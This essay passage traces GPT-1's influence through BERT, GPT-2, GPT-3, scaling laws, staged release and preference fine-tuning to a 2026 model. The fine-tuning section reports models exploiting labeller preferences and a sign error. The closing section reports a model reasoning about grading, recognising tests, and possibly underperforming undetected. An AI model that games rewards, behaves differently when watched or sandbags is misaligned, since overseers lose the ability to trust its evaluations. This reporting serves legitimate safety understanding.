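These results support part of the hypothesis. The network had some ability to do the tasks before it was given any labels, which counts against the view that pre-training merely supplies a convenient starting point for fine-tuning. But the results do not establish that the network acquired this ability *because* it helps with prediction. Many things improve over a month of training, and two that improve together need not be cause and effect. The CoLA test is also close to the training objective, since a network that predicts English well will give "kettle the filled she" a low probability whether or not it has anything like a separate judgment of grammar.

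A stronger test would be to find the part of the network that does the task, disable it and measure whether next-token prediction gets worse. The sentiment-neuron team had come closer to this by setting a unit's value by hand, which changed the text the model then generated. In its post, OpenAI acknowledged that competing explanations remained and asked how much of the benefit came from processing broader context and how much from knowledge of the world.

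### The limitations OpenAI named

Besides the compute that pre-training requires, OpenAI's post lists two limitations. The first is that books and online text give an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate picture of the world, and models learn and exploit biases in their data. For instance, a model trained on entailment pairs might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "not", and score well as long as the test data has the same pattern.

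The second is brittle generalisation. Language models of the time behaved in surprising ways on inputs that were designed to make them fail or were unlike their training data, and OpenAI wrote that its approach was "not immune to these issues". OpenAI also reported some progress on a test by Glockner and colleagues, which checks whether entailment systems can handle changes to single words. GPT-1 scored 83.75%, about the same as KIM, a system that used WordNet, a hand-built database of how words are related.

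### BERT's challenge

Four months after GPT-1, Devlin and colleagues released BERT, which they trained on a different objective to avoid GPT-1's one-way mask. They hid 15% of the tokens and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. If "kettle" is missing from "She filled the kettle and made a pot of tea", BERT can use "tea" to work it out, while GPT-1 has to predict it from "She filled the" alone. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage really followed another.

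The smaller version of BERT had 12 layers and 110 million parameters, a size Devlin and colleagues chose to match GPT-1. Excluding one faulty dataset, its average score on the GLUE tasks was 79.6, against 75.1 for GPT-1. The gap in official GLUE scores was wider, 80.5 against 72.8, but the 80.5 belongs to a larger BERT with 340 million parameters. Nearly three-quarters of the smaller model's lead comes from the four tasks with the least training data, including RTE, where it scored 10.4 points higher than GPT-1.

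BERT had other advantages, however. Its training text included 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia as well as GPT-1's book collection. It trained on larger batches, and Devlin and colleagues chose the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each task. To isolate the effect of direction, they trained two further models on the same data with the same settings, both without the passage-order task:

| Dataset | Hidden tokens, both directions | Left to right |
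|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| QNLI | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| MRPC | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD | 87.9 | 77.8 |

On SQuAD, where the model has to find the exact words in a passage that answer a question, a model that read in one direction scored about 10 points lower than one that read in both. On three of the other four tasks, the difference was under two points.

The extra text probably explains little of BERT's lead. Devlin and colleagues' left-to-right model trained on about four times as much text as GPT-1 but was not clearly better. Phang and colleagues reran GPT-1 on the same kind of held-out examples and got 81.2 on MultiNLI, 93.2 on SST-2 and 80.1 on MRPC. Devlin and colleagues' model scored higher on MultiNLI but lower on SST-2 and MRPC. These results also suggest that a better left-to-right model was possible, especially on MRPC, where GPT-1 had the benefit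 of processing the two sentences in both orders. BERT's 9-point lead over the left-to-right model on MRPC may therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of reading in one direction.

### Left-to-right models since BERT

Later experiments with better controls mostly support Devlin and colleagues' conclusion about small models. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with up to a billion parameters on up to two trillion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in objective and direction of attention. A bidirectional model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on MultiNLI, while a left-to-right model with 400 million scored 88.2. The left-to-right models were better at generative tasks.

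Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the objectives across 38 models and also found that hiding tokens generally worked better for classification and especially for question answering. But models trained left to right learned faster at first and were less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning. They also did at least as well at labelling individual words, such as names, although Devlin and colleagues had expected left-to-right training to do real harm there. One reason may be that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues let every model use both directions during fine-tuning. With a fixed computing budget, training left to right first and then switching to hidden tokens gave the best results.

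Small bidirectional models are still a sensible choice in 2026 for sorting text into fixed categories. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that they matched or beat large language models prompted with written instructions, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost.

On broader tests of language understanding, left-to-right models lead. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that "large language model" now mainly means a decoder-only model. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) traces these models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and its o1 model reached 91.8% in late 2024, above the estimated expert level of 89.8%. The test has since become too easy to be useful. The lead of left-to-right models reflects size as well as method, because laboratories have built very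 few large bidirectional models. Weller and colleagues note that the top systems for representing text for search and classification have 7 billion parameters or more and started as left-to-right models. They expect a bidirectional model with 3 billion parameters would beat these systems.

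## How did the paper lead to GPT-2, GPT-3 and present concerns about AI risk?

In its 2018 post, OpenAI listed scale first among its directions for further work. Its researchers had noticed that as the language model got better at prediction, it also tended to do better on other tasks. They had trained GPT-1 on only one machine and a few thousand books, so OpenAI saw "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data.

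GPT-2 and GPT-3, both much larger models, followed within two years. They kept GPT-1's training objective and, with small changes, its decoder-only transformer, but no longer used a separate fine-tuned copy of the model for each task.

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | about 5 GB of books | 40 GB of web pages | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |
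| Longest input (tokens) | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 0.96 | about 12 (outside estimate) | 3,640 |
| Main way of setting a task | fine-tuning on labelled examples | a prompt without examples | a prompt, usually with 10 to 100 examples |

The GPT-2 compute figure is rough. The blogger dynomight collected four estimates, which ranged from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, and settled on 10²¹.

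### GPT-2: tasks without labelled examples

For GPT-2, OpenAI replaced the novels with about 8 million web pages. To avoid the gibberish common in bulk web data, the team used only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had shared through links with a score of at least 3. It took the score as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting or funny.

In the GPT-1 paper, the zero-shot tests were a side experiment meant to explain why pre-training helps. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) made zero-shot performance its main claim and argued why it should work. Suppose a web page contains an English sentence, the words "which translates as" and a French sentence. A language model is trained to predict every token in this text, while a translation system has the same objective but only for the French tokens. A network that gave the best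 possible probabilities at every position would therefore also give the best possible probabilities for the translation.

The argument applies to a perfect predictor, which no real training run produces. Even the largest GPT-2 could still improve on its own training text. So the team trained four sizes of model on the same data, the smallest with 12 blocks like GPT-1, and compared their performance. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 46.0% for the smallest model to 63.2% for the largest. The previous best was 59.2%, and people score above 95%. Without a filter that ruled out very common words, the largest model scored 52.7%.

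### GPT-3: tasks from examples in the prompt

GPT-2 was still a poor substitute for a fine-tuned system on most practical tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, pointed out that GPT-2 answered 4% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The paper's remedy was to use a model over a hundred times larger and to put examples of the task in the prompt. A prompt might contain several solved sums, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" with the answer 124, and then an unsolved one. The model answers by continuing the text, and its parameters don't change.

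On some of GPT-1's old tests, this worked better than fine-tuning had two years earlier:

| Dataset | GPT-1, fine-tuned | GPT-3, examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 78.6 | 93.0 |
| RTE (entailment) | 56.0 | 71.5 |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| RACE (school exams) | 59.0 | 50.2 |

The RACE figure for GPT-3 combines scores of 58.5 on middle-school questions and 46.8 on high-school ones. The COPA and RTE scores come from small development sets of 100 and 277 questions, so the comparison is approximate. Still, GPT-3, with 1,500 times GPT-1's parameters, did worse on RACE than the fine-tuned GPT-1. Brown and colleagues suspected that reading text in only one direction was part of the cause. Devlin and colleagues had made the same objection to GPT-1.

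It is unclear how much GPT-3 learns from the examples in a prompt, as it may only recognise a task from its training. Brown and colleagues thought the answer varied by task, and some of their best evidence for real learning came from artificial puzzles. In one, they inserted a random character between each pair of letters in a word, and the model had to recover the word. GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles without examples and 67% with a hundred.

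Training on web text also made it more likely that test questions would appear in the training data, a problem GPT-1 had mostly avoided by training on novels. OpenAI tried to remove these questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have been too expensive. When the team rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that did not overlap with its training data, most results hardly changed.

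### Predicting the gains from scale

A model the size of GPT-3 was a large bet, and OpenAI had a formula to support it. Four months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many transformers of different sizes and fitted curves to their *loss*. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. For models with enough data and training time, the fitted *scaling law* was

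$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. With ten times as many parameters, the loss is multiplied by $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, so it falls by about 16%.

For a network with GPT-1's 85 million non-embedding parameters, trained on web text, the formula gives a loss of 2.87. Multiplying the parameters by ten lowers the loss to 2.41, and doing so again lowers it to 2.02. The returns diminish predictably. The second increase adds ten times as many parameters as the first but lowers the loss by 0.39 instead of 0.46. The network's shape mattered much less, since models of the same size but very different depth and width had losses within a few percent of each other.

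The formula was fitted to experiments and has no accepted theory behind it. It can't hold forever, because the loss would eventually fall nearly to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a constant floor to the basic law, and treats it as a local model because the slope can differ between settings. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of levelling off in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 departed only slightly from the trend when it extended the range of compute a hundredfold.

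In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. This overturned the Kaplan team's recommendation to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and comparatively little on more text. Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. A run partway through its schedule has a higher loss than one planned to stop at that point, so their estimates for shorter training were too pessimistic.

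To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had 1.7. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

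### Abilities that nobody specified

Researchers can't tell what a model will be able to do from a forecast of its loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and GPT-3's arithmetic was soon an example. The version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and scored less than 10% on every other kind of arithmetic problem tested. The version with 175 billion scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. The researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

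GPT-3 could add numbers, though nobody had trained it to. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. The worry for AI safety is that the same process could produce a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, which the developer would discover only by testing the finished model.

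The arithmetic result is weaker evidence of sudden change than it looks, because an answer counted only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about 12% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 73%, so steady progress on digits can look like a jump in the score. Most of GPT-3's other results rose fairly smoothly with size, but a smooth curve helps forecast an ability only if somebody has thought to measure that ability in smaller models.

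### Progress through compute

If larger models are predictably better, a laboratory can make progress by spending more on compute, and rivals that want to keep up have to spend more too. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, training compute grew 3,800-fold in under two years, doubling about every two months. Part of that growth was catching up, since GPT-1 used little compute compared with the largest training runs of its time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that training compute doubled every 4.8 months across 36 notable language systems from 2009 to 2022.

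Other developers soon copied the approach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, describes Google's Meena and the later Jurassic-1 as inspired by GPT. By early 2022, at least three models of the same general type had more parameters than GPT-3, the largest with 530 billion. Several had trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this was far too few for models that large.

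Competition of this kind could lead developers to spend less time on safety testing, though figures on compute can't show whether it did. Performance also depends on more than compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on the same compute budget because it divided that budget better between parameters and text. The diminishing returns in the scaling law limit how many organisations can take part, because few can pay for the next step if each one costs ten times as much as the last.

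### Deciding what to release

OpenAI published GPT-1's parameters so that others would not have to repeat the month of pre-training. Eight months later, it released only the smallest version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was concerned people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for instance in fake news articles, impersonation and spam.

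In May 2019 this became a *staged release*, in which OpenAI published larger versions one at a time and watched for misuse before releasing the next. It also gave selected partners access to bigger versions for research. OpenAI released the full model that November.

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. One objection was that people had long been able to fake media with tools such as Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model.

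Five groups did so within months, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, which also reports that OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released. Brown and colleagues later wrote that they had seen GPT-2 discussed on forums devoted to fraud and misinformation when it came out, but had seen no successful deployments. On this evidence, the critics were right about GPT-2's immediate danger. The case for practising caution before it was needed is harder to dismiss. Brown and colleagues asked people to tell real news articles of about 200 words from ones GPT-3 had written, and the participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

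OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters, and offered access through an online service instead.

### Fine-tuning on human preferences

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made fine-tuning unnecessary for many tasks, but developers soon returned to it to control how their models behaved. A network trained to continue web text will continue an insult as readily as a recipe. Developers wanted responses that were helpful and polite, but they had no dataset of correct answers for those qualities.

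Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked out a method at OpenAI using a mid-sized GPT-2:

1. The model writes four continuations of a text, and a person picks the best.
2. A second copy of the network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the choice by giving each continuation a score.
3. The first model then trains by *reinforcement learning*: it writes continuations, and training makes those with high rewards more probable.

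The reward model's design comes almost directly from the GPT-1 paper, which the researchers cite as its source. The model has one new layer and compares the four continuations in the same way that GPT-1 compared the candidate answers to an exam question.

If the score $r$ were the only reward, the model could drift into nonsense that happened to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

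$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the continuation, $\rho$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the model being trained. If training has made a continuation eight times as probable, the penalty is $\beta \log 8$, or about $2.08\beta$.

With only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. It had learned what the hired labellers rewarded. They preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, probably because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate.

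A programming error showed how much the model's behaviour depends on the reward. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English.

The method nonetheless became central to later systems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3, using prompts that customers had submitted, and called the result InstructGPT. The architecture did not change. Labellers found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate than GPT-3's and better at following explicit constraints in the instructions. But they were judging what the model wrote, and as in Ziegler's experiments, a model can earn approval without having the aims its developers intended.

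### The GPT line in 2026

Brown and colleagues had expected prediction alone to reach its limits. They suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images, and thought that useful systems might be better seen as "taking goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, fits that description. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can operate a computer and browse the web, and attributes it to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

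Giving a model tools increases the harm that its mistakes or misuse can cause. GPT-1's worst failure was a wrong answer on a test. According to OpenAI's safety summary, GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI puts the model in its "Critical" category for cyber capabilities.

Developers still judge whether their training has worked largely by testing the model, and these tests are becoming harder to interpret. Like other recent systems, GPT-6 Astra writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning sometimes concerns how the answer will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Apollo, an outside group that tested the model, wrote that because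 the model recognised tests more often, its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports both this finding and OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it."
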